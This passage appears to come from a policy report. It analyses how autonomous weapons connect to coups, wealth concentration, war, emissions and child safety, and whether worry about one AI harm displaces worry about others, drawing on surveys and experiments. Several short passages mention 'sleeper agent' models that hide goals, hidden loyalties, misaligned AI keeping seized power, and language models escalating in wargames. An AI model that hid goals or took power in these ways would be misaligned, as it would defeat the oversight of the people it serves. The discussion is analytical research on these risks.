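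Nobody has staged a coup like this. The evidence that one could happen is indirect, and comes from the history of ordinary coups and from experiments in which researchers built "sleeper agent" models that hide a goal until they can act on it. Davidson and his co-authors also write about AI that surpasses top human experts at planning, weapons design and hacking. The drones that hit Zaporizhzhia have no such abilities. Software that recognises propane tanks can't arrest a minister or occupy a television station, so present autonomous weapons do little to make a coup possible. The mechanism is plausible for future robots that can do most of what soldiers do.

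A less dramatic version of this danger needs much less technology. Roff, on the blog Duck of Minerva, argues that autonomous weapons are as much a domestic matter as an international one. A reader replied with the example of riot-control robots that still need remote operators. A regime would need fewer operators than riot police, so it would have fewer people to keep loyal, and superiors could check digital records of what each operator did. This version seems more likely because it doesn't require robot soldiers. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a comparison of AI systems that enable authoritarianism, gives this view some support. The same features, including gaps in oversight and the merging of administrative and military infrastructure, appear under both democratic and autocratic governments, and they don't depend on accurate or advanced AI. But the comparison covers AI systems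 in general, so it can't establish how much weapons contribute.

The danger may be smaller than Davidson and his co-authors think. Armies may refuse to buy machines that someone could turn against the state. The three authors accept that armies will be cautious, but they expect competition to rush them. Engineers could in principle build weapons that refuse unlawful orders, though the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’* calls that idea a non-starter with armies.

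*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a cyber-attack on an automated force may put the attacker in command of it, not just disable it. A dictator with a robot army would therefore have to fear hackers instead of generals. He may also distrust the robots themselves. *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's article for the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, concedes that people who want power may hesitate to use AI that doesn't reliably pursue their goals, since it might turn on them. If so, better alignment would remove an obstacle to a coup.

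In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a strong foreign enemy also helps to keep officers loyal, since if they overthrew the government they would then have to defeat that enemy. Automating the army might weaken this restraint, because a human army may split after a coup, while an automated one would simply have a new commander, who could use it against the enemy immediately.

Even a successful seizure of power is not necessarily a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) asks anyone who predicts one to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. Davidson and his co-authors answer the second question by arguing that once machines have replaced workers and soldiers, strikes no longer stop anything and civil disobedience loses most of its force.

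Some readers of their summary on the forum LessWrong worried that fear of coups could make matters worse, because a leader who believes in the danger might install allies to supervise AI companies or race faster against China. Another reader objected that a coup might prevent something worse. Suppose a human seizure of power loses 10 per cent of the future's value, and a takeover by misaligned AI loses all of it. A coup that ruled out an AI takeover would then do more good than harm on average if the chance of such a takeover was otherwise above 10 per cent.

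The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption behind it is doubtful. A reply in the same discussion points out that the plotter would have to trust AI systems without human supervision, because most humans would oppose the plan. Misaligned systems could then very easily keep the power for themselves. If the systems did hand power to the plotter, they were probably already aligned, so the coup did little to prevent harm from misaligned AI.

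### Wealth and the control of weapons

Wealth matters to the control of weapons only if its owners can use it to gain that control. Being rich does not in itself give a billionaire command of any troops, and a general may command an army on a modest salary.

A small group may not need weapons to gain power. 80,000 Hours treats economic forces and coups as separate routes to power, and expects them to reinforce each other because money buys political influence and control of a government makes it easier to get rich. For example, an interview with 80,000 Hours about the article describes a scenario in which elections continue as normal and the candidate who offers voters the nicest material benefits wins. People are content because they are getting richer, while a small group of oligarchs decides American foreign policy and what to invest in.

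Defence contracts are the best place to look for a direct link between autonomous weapons and other AI harms. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each, to develop AI for national security work. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, describe earlier steps. In 2023 the software company Palantir demonstrated a platform that uses large language models to recommend military decisions, including which missiles or aircraft to deploy. OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses of its products in early 2024. Kratos, an American defence company, offers its Valkyrie combat drone for between $2 million and $5 million and says it can build several hundred a year.

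These deals give companies money and governments military capability. If a defence ministry buys a hundred Valkyries from Kratos for between $200 million and $500 million, the ministry, not Kratos's shareholders, decides where they fly. So the contracts are good evidence that some technology companies profit from military AI, but not that their owners control weapons.

A supplier can still keep some control by refusing to supply. In 2018 Google's employees restrained the company by protesting against a Pentagon contract that could have led to more accurate drone strikes, and Google cancelled it as a result. Davidson and his co-authors fear that executives will no longer face this restraint once they replace most of their engineers with AI. A ministry can protect itself against a single supplier by having others, as the Pentagon did in 2025. That protection would fail if one company's models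 became much better than everyone else's, and it wouldn't help against a hidden loyalty that nobody had detected.

The low price of some autonomous weapons weakens their link to concentrated wealth and power. The computers in the Zaporizhzhia drones cost a few hundred dollars each. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect autonomous weapons to spread to many armies, because much of the software is free and the engineers who can adapt it are not scarce. A small state or a militia could then have weapons that once only a rich country could afford. That would spread violence more widely without concentrating wealth or power.

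### Weapons and the likelihood of war

Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons would make war easier to start, even if they complied with basic military ethics and killed no more civilians than human soldiers would, an assumption they call optimistic. Sending machines instead of soldiers would make attacking politically easier, as Asaro also argues. If the target is a much weaker country, this removes much of the domestic opposition to a war of aggression. Between equally matched countries, it makes small clashes more likely, and these can escalate. A weaker country that can't deter the attacker by killing its soldiers may turn to terrorism or assassination. Having fewer people on the battlefield also means there are fewer witnesses to war crimes.

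If replacing soldiers with machines makes it politically easier to go to war, engineers can't fix the problem by improving the weapons. More capable machines would replace more soldiers and make going to war easier still.

Even if autonomous weapons make wars more frequent, fewer people might die overall. If machines cut the average number of deaths per war by 60 per cent, total deaths would still fall unless wars became at least two and a half times as frequent (1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5). Nobody can confidently say how much more frequent wars would become, because no country has yet started one with a mainly autonomous force. Simmons-Edler and colleagues rely instead on research about the past century, in which a power that gained dominance through new military technology sometimes faced more small conflicts and more terrorism. That is a reasonable warning, but those technologies differed in many ways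 from autonomous weapons.

The war in Ukraine is the best later evidence, but it is ambiguous. Russia invaded in 2022 with human soldiers and has kept fighting despite enormous casualties, so the deaths of soldiers did not decisively restrain at least one government. They may restrain democracies more, because voters can punish a government for its losses. Both sides also adopted autonomous guidance after the war had begun, largely to cope with jamming, so their use of it is weak evidence of whether such weapons make governments readier to attack.

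For more direct evidence on escalation, Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite a 2024 wargame simulation by Rivera and colleagues in which language models played countries and chose their actions. The models tended to escalate, sometimes setting off arms races or calling for nuclear weapons, for reasons that were hard to follow. This is a warning against letting language models make such decisions, but it is weaker evidence about autonomous weapons, whose software picks targets and doesn't decide a country's strategy. To address accidents, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement", similar to the rules the United States and the Soviet Union once agreed on for their navies' encounters at sea. It would give rivals a forum for sharing information about the systems they deploy. Such an agreement could stop a malfunction from becoming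 a battle, but it would not deter a government that wanted a war and no longer worried about losing its own soldiers.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend that no army send autonomous weapons into combat without a meaningful human presence on the same battlefield, because they want the risk to an attacker's own people to remain a restraint. This would mean asking governments to expose soldiers to avoidable danger, and it's hard to imagine many defence ministers agreeing.

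### Military value and open research

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also predict that once armies depend on autonomous weapons, governments will treat machine learning as a defence technology and will restrict exports, censor publications and limit where researchers can travel. These restrictions would be a harm in themselves, and they could worsen other AI harms by hindering the people who study why chatbots fail, who belong to the same research community.

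By 2024 there was some evidence that autonomous weapons could lead governments to restrict AI research. The United States had blocked exports of advanced chips to China, refused visas to some Chinese researchers and blacklisted several Chinese universities for contributing to AI weapons. An earlier case is Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist whom the United States expelled early in the Cold War and who went on to found China's rocket programme. But governments had several reasons for the recent measures, including economic rivalry and fear of powerful general-purpose AI, so autonomous weapons were not the only cause.

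Chip controls are a poor way to stop lethal autonomous weapons. The onboard computer that Shield AI lists for its V-Bat drone performs 100 trillion operations a second. The American export limit at the time was 4,800 trillion, 48 times as much. Lowering the limit to cover such chips would also restrict delivery robots and many other civilian machines. Simmons-Edler and colleagues think it makes more sense to protect trained weapons models and the military data behind them.

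Later policy has partly matched the prediction by Simmons-Edler and colleagues, but national security has been used to argue for deregulation as well as for control. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes American politicians and companies using rivalry with China to argue for fewer rules on AI. A government can combine this with the restrictions that Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear, by keeping foreigners out of its laboratories while leaving its own companies alone.

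### Weapons and emissions

If an autonomous weapon's computer draws 25 watts during a 30-minute flight, it uses 12.5 watt-hours, roughly the capacity of a phone battery. A million such flights would use 12.5 megawatt-hours. The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, about 39 million times as much, so they used as much electricity as the million flights in less than a second.

Twenty-five watts is a realistic figure for a drone's onboard computer. According to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, the V-Bat's specifications match a module called the Jetson Orin NX. Nvidia originally rated the 16-gigabyte version at 10 to 25 watts, and a later software update allows up to 40. At 40 watts, the million flights would still come to only one part in 24 million. The Jetson TX2, an older module in Russia's Lancet drone, normally runs on 15 watts or less. A drone's motors use far more power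 than its computer, but they would also do so with a human pilot.

Burning a target can emit far more carbon dioxide than powering the drone's onboard computer. If a drone sets fire to two tonnes of propane, the fire releases about six tonnes of carbon dioxide, which is about as much as a gas power station would emit to run the onboard computers for a million drone flights. But the fire's emissions come from war, which is not what people who worry about data centres are concerned about.

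Training the software takes more electricity than running it on one flight. But robots have to carry their computers, so they use much smaller models than chatbots do. Large language models that advise commanders could use more electricity, because they run in data centres. If a 100-megawatt data centre ran at full power all year and used 2 per cent of its electricity for military customers, that share would be about 17,500 megawatt-hours, or 1,400 times the figure for the million flights. It would still be less than one part in 25,000 of what all data centres use.

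The 2 per cent is invented because the real figure is hard to find. A data centre may serve a bank, a film-streaming company and a defence ministry on the same day, and its owner has no general duty to publish how much electricity each one used. The greenhouse-gas inventories that countries send to the United Nations don't show this either, because they list electricity for a rented data centre under power generation, whoever the customer is. Countries also don't have to report a separate total for their armed forces' emissions.

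The onboard computers in autonomous weapons add almost nothing to AI's emissions. The military share of data centre use is unknown, and it could grow if armies use language models heavily. There isn't yet enough evidence to call autonomous weapons a significant cause of data centre emissions, or to rule out that military AI as a whole will become one.

### Weapons and child safety

Autonomous weapons will kill some children if armies use them in towns. A target profile based on heat, shape and movement may not separate a tall 13-year-old from a short soldier. However, Harvard's Belfer Center describes systems that can pause an attack when they detect passing civilians or the symbols that mark humanitarian sites. Such a system might protect a school better than a tired gunner does. But if cheaper wars become more frequent, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear, more children could die even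 if armies take more care in each attack.

All of this concerns children as casualties of war, whereas people who worry about AI and child safety are usually thinking of chatbots and abuse images. The link from weapons to those harms is weak, since there is no known mechanism by which drone targeting would affect a chatbot's conversation with a teenager.

Target-recognition software and chatbots share a technical weakness. Engineers train both on examples and can't fully predict how either will behave in a situation unlike those examples. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists opaque decisions, behaviour that shifts with new inputs, and performance that degrades after deployment as problems with AI in weapons. A company that sells a chatbot to teenagers faces at least some of these problems too. But stopping a drone from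 mistaking tractors for tanks doesn't make any chatbot safer. General research on why neural networks fail could help with both, but it wouldn't stop an offender from making abuse images with a generator that works properly.

### Competition as a common cause

Two harms can grow together because they share a cause. The best candidate here is competition, which pushes armies to make weapons more autonomous and AI companies to move faster.

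Sparrow described this pressure in armies, where a weapon that needs human approval tends to lose to one that doesn't. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that AI weapons can be much cheaper than traditional ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that commanders who compare human operators with AI systems will replace the operators, and that refusing to do so may come to look irresponsible. The routine use of last-mile autonomy in Ukraine fits this account well, although a human there still picks the target.

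Companies face a similar pressure. A company that expects its rival to build a larger data centre has a reason to build one too, and the extra electricity use adds to emissions. If it expects the rival to release a companion chatbot in the spring, it has a reason to cut short its own tests with teenage users. The company that wins this competition may collect most of the profits.

Governments can respond to the pressure by weakening regulation. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He quotes OpenAI warning the US government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which supporters defended as necessary to stay ahead of China. It would probably have blocked some state rules on children's chatbots,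 so an argument about national security could have made children less safe. But the moratorium never became law, so political opposition can evidently stop this mechanism.

Abiri also reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. If a lead disappears that quickly, a country gains very little by dropping its safety rules to get one. However, most of his evidence about motives is what politicians and companies say in public, and a company that dislikes regulation has a reason to mention China whether or not it is worried. Several scholars he cites, including Paul Scharre and Peter Asaro, question the idea of an AI arms race. Even if they are right, competition could still cause harm, because governments act on the rivalry they believe exists.

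Less competition would not reduce every harm. Hadshar accepts, in an article for 80,000 Hours, that a single AI developer would have less reason to skimp on safety, and that great-power war would no longer be a risk if one country held all the power. But both scenarios involve extreme power concentration. Competition between AI companies can spread wealth and capability by giving more people access to good models and keeping any one owner from taking all the profit. Someone worried about both autonomous weapons and wealth concentration might therefore want less military rivalry but more competition between companies.

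A narrow agreement could manage military competition over AI without preventing commercial competition. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* suggests that each country might insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their military systems. Each would then give up some speed in return for facing a slower enemy. Inspectors would have trouble verifying compliance, because a software update can remove a drone's need for human control overnight. Because the agreement would cover only military systems, AI companies would have the same reasons as before to build data centres and rush out chatbots.

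## When people worry more about one AI harm, do they worry less about another?

According to the distraction claim, attention to one AI harm reduces attention to another. People usually make this claim about existential risk, the risk that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes several versions. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that talk of existential risk lets technology companies look responsible while escaping pressure over the harm their products already do, and that politicians use it in much the same way. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru considers such talk a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. A critic could make a similar claim about autonomous weapons, for example that frightening stories about drones keep parents from noticing what chatbots say to their children.

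These arguments are partly about institutions, and a parliament can neglect a harm that voters still care about. But they often also assume that ordinary people who become more worried about one harm become less worried about another. Most of the evidence is against that assumption, although very little of it concerns weapons.

### Do worries about AI go together?

*Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a survey that the website Clearer Thinking ran in October 2025 with 403 people in the United States, recruited online. Participants saw 16 possible concerns about AI, one at a time and in random order, and rated each from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned").

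People worried most about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. Autonomous weapons, which the survey called "slaughterbots", came sixth by average rating, just behind concentration of power, and inequality caused by AI came eleventh. The order in the middle of the list is not very reliable, because the margins of error of neighbouring concerns overlap. Every concern except the suffering of AI systems averaged above 2 ("somewhat concerned"), so worry was spread across nearly all the harms.

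People who rated one AI harm as a high concern tended to rate the others highly too. All 120 pairs of concerns were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48 on a scale from −1 to 1. If people who worried about weapons had little worry left for inequality, the correlation between those two ratings should have been negative.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that two sets of answers have in common. For an average pair of harms, with a correlation of 0.48, that share is about 23 per cent. This is a fairly strong connection for a survey of attitudes, but someone can still worry a lot about one harm and little about another.

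Travis M. also reports a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits that could explain many answers at once. For instance, if pupils who do well in algebra also do well in geometry and physics, a general ability at mathematics may explain much of the pattern. In the survey, a single factor explained about half the variation in all 16 ratings, and Travis M. interprets it as a person's overall level of concern about AI. This is not really a second piece of evidence, because when 16 questions have an average correlation of 0.48, one factor will explain about half the variation almost automatically ((1 + 15 × 0.48) ÷ 16 = 0.51).

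Answering style can inflate correlations like these, because some people tick high numbers whatever the question and others rarely go above 2. A simple model treats each rating as the sum of a person's real concern and their habit of ticking high or low. If real concern about weapons were unrelated to real concern about inequality, the habit would have to explain 48 per cent of the variation in each rating to produce a correlation of 0.48. That seems too much, so answering style probably explains only part of the correlation.

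A more serious problem is that comparing people can't show how one person's worries affect each other. Suppose each person has a fixed amount of worry, 60 units for Marta and 20 for Paul, and both divide it equally between weapons and chatbots. Marta worries more than Paul about both, which makes the correlation positive. But if she reads about a drone strike and moves 10 units to weapons, her worry about chatbots falls from 30 to 20. The survey is good evidence that the public isn't split into camps that each fear one harm and are relaxed about the others, but it can't rule out that one worry displaces another within a person.

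The survey shows faint signs of a political divide. More conservative respondents were slightly less concerned about inequality (a correlation of −0.22, or about 5 per cent of the variation), but conservatism was not comparably linked to concern about weapons. Women were slightly more concerned than men about both inequality and weapons. A campaign against autonomous weapons might lose some conservative supporters if it also demanded that AI companies share their profits, but the survey suggests that the loss would be small.

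The survey did not ask about the environmental effects of data centres or children's access to inappropriate content, both of which Travis M. lists among concerns that became more prominent during the study. It asked about relationships with AI companions, but not specifically about children's. The survey therefore connects worry about weapons with worry about inequality and power, but cannot show how it relates to worry about emissions or child safety.

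### What headlines about extinction do to other worries

An experiment can show how increasing one worry affects others, because the researchers control what each person reads. Clearer Thinking ran a weak version of such an experiment. About half its respondents saw a one-sentence definition of each concern, and the others also saw a longer description with examples. The average rating was 0.14 points higher in the group that saw the longer descriptions, on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment doesn't directly test the distraction claim, which is about people who hear mainly about one harm, because that group read more about every harm.

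Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim more directly. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI threatening humanity's existence. Another group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the style was consistent.

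Participants then judged existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked whether AI could cause each outcome. They came to think that this question mixed up two things, so in the second they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In the third, with 4,800 Americans, they asked all three questions.

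The headlines made people take existential risk more seriously, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If concern about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen at the same time. The table shows how much those ratings changed compared with the control group.

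| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
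| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjustment is needed because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four would probably pass the usual 5 per cent test by chance.

Six of the seven changes are increases, although only one of them is clearly more than chance. The exception is a drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened. Distraction would produce a drop like this, and the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the third experiment had 1,800 more participants and found a small increase instead. Its figures imply a 95 per cent margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 points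 to a rise of about 0.4, so a large drop is unlikely. Because people rated one statement of each kind in the second experiment and all of them in the third, a slight suspicion that distraction lowers perceived impact is still reasonable.

The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Hoes as concluding that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". Hoes is right to include "automatically", because the experiments tested a narrow situation in which the immediate harms were things like bias, misinformation and job losses. The published experiments did not test whether worry about autonomous weapons reduces worry about emissions, children or wealth.

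The results also cover only one direction. Even if people still worry about lost jobs after reading about extinction, they might worry less about extinction after reading about lost jobs. A story about a real drone strike might also affect readers differently from a story about a hypothetical catastrophe. The strike in Zaporizhzhia killed three people whose names and ages are known, and readers may find it harder to put out of mind than a warning about superintelligence.

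Reading five headlines is also different from seeing two years of news coverage. Participants answered in the same survey in which they read the headlines, so the experiments don't show how long any effect lasted. The three main questions were about what AI will do, which is not quite the same as worry, since someone can believe that chatbots are as dangerous as ever and still stop thinking about them. The experiments also measured whether people would sign a petition, which is closer to action, but the article doesn't report the result.

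*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) sensibly concludes that the experiments count against a simple version of the claim that worrying about one AI harm distracts individuals from others, but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

### Is there a finite pool of worry?

Psychologists suggested that one worry might displace another long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer proposed that people have limited emotional resources for coping with bad events. In the 1990s, Elke Weber developed this into the "finite pool of worry" to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. If the pool is finite, parents who become frightened of drones will worry less about their children's use of chatbots.

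The rival theory is that worry spreads. The father's fear of drones makes him uneasy about AI in general, so he becomes more suspicious of the chatbot too. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* calls this affect generalisation, and distinguishes both theories from a third possibility, that people deliberately put some risks aside for a while. A family may decide that air pollution can wait until a pandemic is over. They are still able to worry about it, and may return to it as soon as they can.

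The 2008 financial crisis seemed to support the idea of a finite pool of worry. Research by Weber and by Lorraine Whitmarsh found that the recession displaced concern about climate change, partly by making people doubt more that the problem was real or serious. COVID-19 was a much better test because it became an enormous new worry within weeks and had little to do with the climate.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after about three months of lockdown. This avoids the problem with Marta and Paul because each person's later answers can be compared with their own earlier ones. Participants rated the seriousness of climate change on four measures, three of which did not change significantly. The fourth, the threat to "you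 and your family", fell by 0.10 points on a five-point scale. Belief that climate change was real and that people were causing it grew very slightly.

The researchers also asked whether COVID-19 or climate change was the bigger threat to the future. For the United Kingdom, 43 per cent chose COVID-19 and 42 per cent chose climate change. For the world, 33 per cent chose COVID-19 and 55 per cent chose climate change. So even in the middle of a lockdown, people who had to choose did not put COVID-19 far ahead of climate change.

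Worry about the climate may also have held steady because other events between the two surveys added as much worry as the pandemic removed. These events included school climate strikes, large protests by Extinction Rebellion and wildfires in Australia. Evensen and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the pandemic affected people's lives much more directly. Only 3 per cent of the sample said that they or a family member had joined the school strikes. The researchers suggest instead that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. If that is right, newer concerns, such as those about autonomous weapons or companion chatbots, may be easier to displace, because fewer people have held them for years.

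People did talk about the climate much less. The same study found that the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 per cent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 per cent between March and August 2020. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, counted every link that Americans shared on Facebook and found that they shared 80 per cent less climate content as COVID-19 spread in the spring. Sharing recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires and droughts. Climate change was no less dangerous in the spring, and no less important to most people, but they were posting about the pandemic instead.

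Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) tested both ideas together in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* and found the same contrast. As attention to COVID-19 increased, attention to climate change decreased but worry about it did not. They conclude that there may be a finite pool of attention, with limited evidence for a finite pool of worry. The result is more credible because it counts somewhat against a theory that Weber, one of the paper's authors, did much to develop.

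The question is not settled. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of young people's mental health, calls the evidence mixed. It cites some research in which worry about the climate fell during the pandemic and some in which it fell during armed conflicts. The research on armed conflicts is especially relevant to autonomous weapons. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025), a study of Ukrainians' concern about the climate, starts from the idea that war is more immediate, tangible and personal than climate change. Someone sheltering from drones in Zaporizhzhia may well have no worry to spare for data centres, but an American who reads about the strike may still have some.

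It is also unclear how well findings about a pandemic and the climate apply to two harms from AI. If worry spreads more easily between similar things, it should spread more easily from drones to chatbots, which people think of as AI, than from a virus to the climate. The correlations in the Clearer Thinking survey are consistent with this, but also with some people simply being more anxious than others.

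A finite pool of attention could still matter a great deal. A mother who spends her evening reading about autonomous drones isn't spending it learning how to set the age controls on a chatbot, even if she would rate both dangers 4 out of 4. But a worry can influence what people support even when they aren't thinking about it. *Credible Threat*, a study of COVID-19 and climate change, found that people who saw either risk as more threatening were more supportive of government spending on research to reduce it.

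Attention to one harm may also draw attention to AI regulation in general. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of warnings about extinction and rose only in late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots, including Adam Raine's. The timing is consistent with this effect, but search volume can't show why people searched or whether they wanted rules on anything besides chatbots.

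### Rating harms and choosing between them

The way a survey asks about AI harms can affect whether concerns about them seem to compete. If people rate each harm separately, they can give all of them the highest score. If they have to choose one, someone who cares about both autonomous weapons and inequality has to leave at least one out.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, although their respondents were researchers and not the general public. In the summer of 2024, they surveyed 4,260 people who had published on AI. A large majority agreed that they worried about AI harming some members of the public more than others, or benefiting them less. But when respondents were asked for the one thing that worried them most, only 3.8 per cent of the answers were about inequality.

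In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. They wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Each person answered 15 questions, and for each one picked the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. This method, called maximum difference scaling, makes people choose between messages, so they can't call everything important.

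Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk came last. The three messages about children had the most consistent scores, so the theme seems to have mattered more than the wording. The mental health messages did badly largely because of one about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average score was about zero.

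Inequality's low score shows only that people found other messages more compelling. A message gains a point when someone picks it as best and loses a point when someone picks it as worst, so some messages have to score below zero even if all 18 make people want to act. The test therefore can't show that a message about children reduced anyone's concern about inequality. It does show that a campaigner who can use only one message would probably recruit more people by talking about children than by talking about inequality.

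There are reasons to be careful with this result. The authors work for campaigning or policy organisations (the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations), and their paper openly argues for mobilising the public. They had already identified jobs and children as promising themes in a survey that June, and then tested their own messages. However, they say that warnings of mortal danger first moved them to act on AI, so they had no obvious reason to want existential risk messages to fail. A bigger limitation is that choosing a message in an online survey doesn't commit anyone to act. In the authors' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

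The test also did not include autonomous weapons or the environment. Weapons of mass destruction kill indiscriminately on a huge scale, while a small drone with a target profile might kill one person. Someone could easily fear AI-designed viruses without having any view about drones. The messages on mass destruction worked best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents, but the test doesn't show whether the same people would respond to messages about autonomous weapons.

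It is also risky to say what "the public" cares about most, because groups differ. People aged 25 to 34 responded more strongly than other age groups to messages about inequality, while those aged 65 and over engaged most strongly with children and jobs. These are differences of emphasis, and the test gave no evidence that the younger group thinks children don't matter.

Concern about AI as a whole also looks different when people rate it on its own than when they rank it against other problems. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60 per cent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. But in their own survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. So autonomous weapons may compete for attention with ordinary wars more than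 with other AI harms.

### What recent polls add

Recent polling suggests that many Americans worry about AI's effects on both children and the environment. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July 2026. Sixty-one per cent expected AI to have a negative effect on children's safety online over the next ten years, and 48 per cent expected a negative effect on the environment. At least 9 per cent of the sample must have expected both, since the two figures add up to 109 per cent. If people who worry about one harm also tend to worry about the other, as they did in the Clearer Thinking survey, the real overlap is much larger.

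Political party divides people less on whether AI will harm children than on whether it will harm the environment. Democrats were 9 percentage points more likely than Republicans to expect harm to children (66 against 57 per cent), but 21 points more likely to expect harm to the environment (58 against 37). The age gap on the environment was even larger, with 67 per cent of people under 30 expecting harm, against 35 per cent of those aged 65 and over. For harm to children, the figures were 66 and 57 per cent. Young adults were the most pessimistic about both, which is hard to reconcile with a simple trade-off between the two worries.

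Americans are also more concerned about AI's environmental effects than about those of some older industries. In September 2025, AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025) found that 41 per cent of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on the environment, compared with 29 per cent for meat production and 23 per cent for air travel. Here too, people rated each industry separately, so the poll doesn't show whether concern about AI has reduced concern about flying.

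Neither poll asked about autonomous weapons or inequality. Combining their results with the Clearer Thinking ranking would not show, for instance, that child safety ranks above weapons, because one survey asked what effect people expected over ten years and the other asked how concerned they were. Someone can expect a small negative effect without being concerned about it.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center survey helps test the distraction claim because 1,241 of its respondents had also answered in February and March 2026. In only about four months, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 per cent. If people had a fixed amount of worry about AI, their other worries about it should have fallen, and if worry spreads easily, they should have become gloomier about AI in general. Neither happened to a noticeable degree. The share who thought that AI's overall effect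 on the country would be negative went from 42 to 39 per cent, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65 to 68. Both changes are within the margin of error.

People may oppose a data centre because of their electricity bills or the noise, without worrying about emissions. Annenberg asked about children's safety only in the summer, so the survey can't show whether that worry fell as opposition to data centres grew.

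## Do the harms compete for law-making, money and research?

The distraction claim is more plausible for institutions than for individuals, because a parliament has limited sitting days and a foundation has limited money, while a voter can be extremely worried about every AI harm at once. Two harms compete if the same body deals with both, has too little of something they both need, and takes it from one to give to the other. Autonomous weapons usually don't meet the first condition, because the people who write rules for them rarely write rules for chatbots, power stations or taxes.

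### Who makes the rules

The European Union's AI Act applies to most uses of AI, but Article 2(3) excludes systems that people sell or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to recital 24, which explains the exclusion, a firm that sells the same recognition software to a tractor maker and an army has to comply with the Act, but the army's own use of the software stays outside it. If the army later gives an armed robot to a police force, the Act covers what the police do with it.

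Other general agreements have similar gaps. Article 3(4) of the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, excludes national defence. The UN General Assembly set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and limited its work to the non-military domain.

Because of these exclusions, work on general AI law takes little time away from work on autonomous weapons, which governments discuss elsewhere. But success in one area doesn't carry over to the other. For example, a strict testing requirement in the AI Act would not require an army to test its drones.

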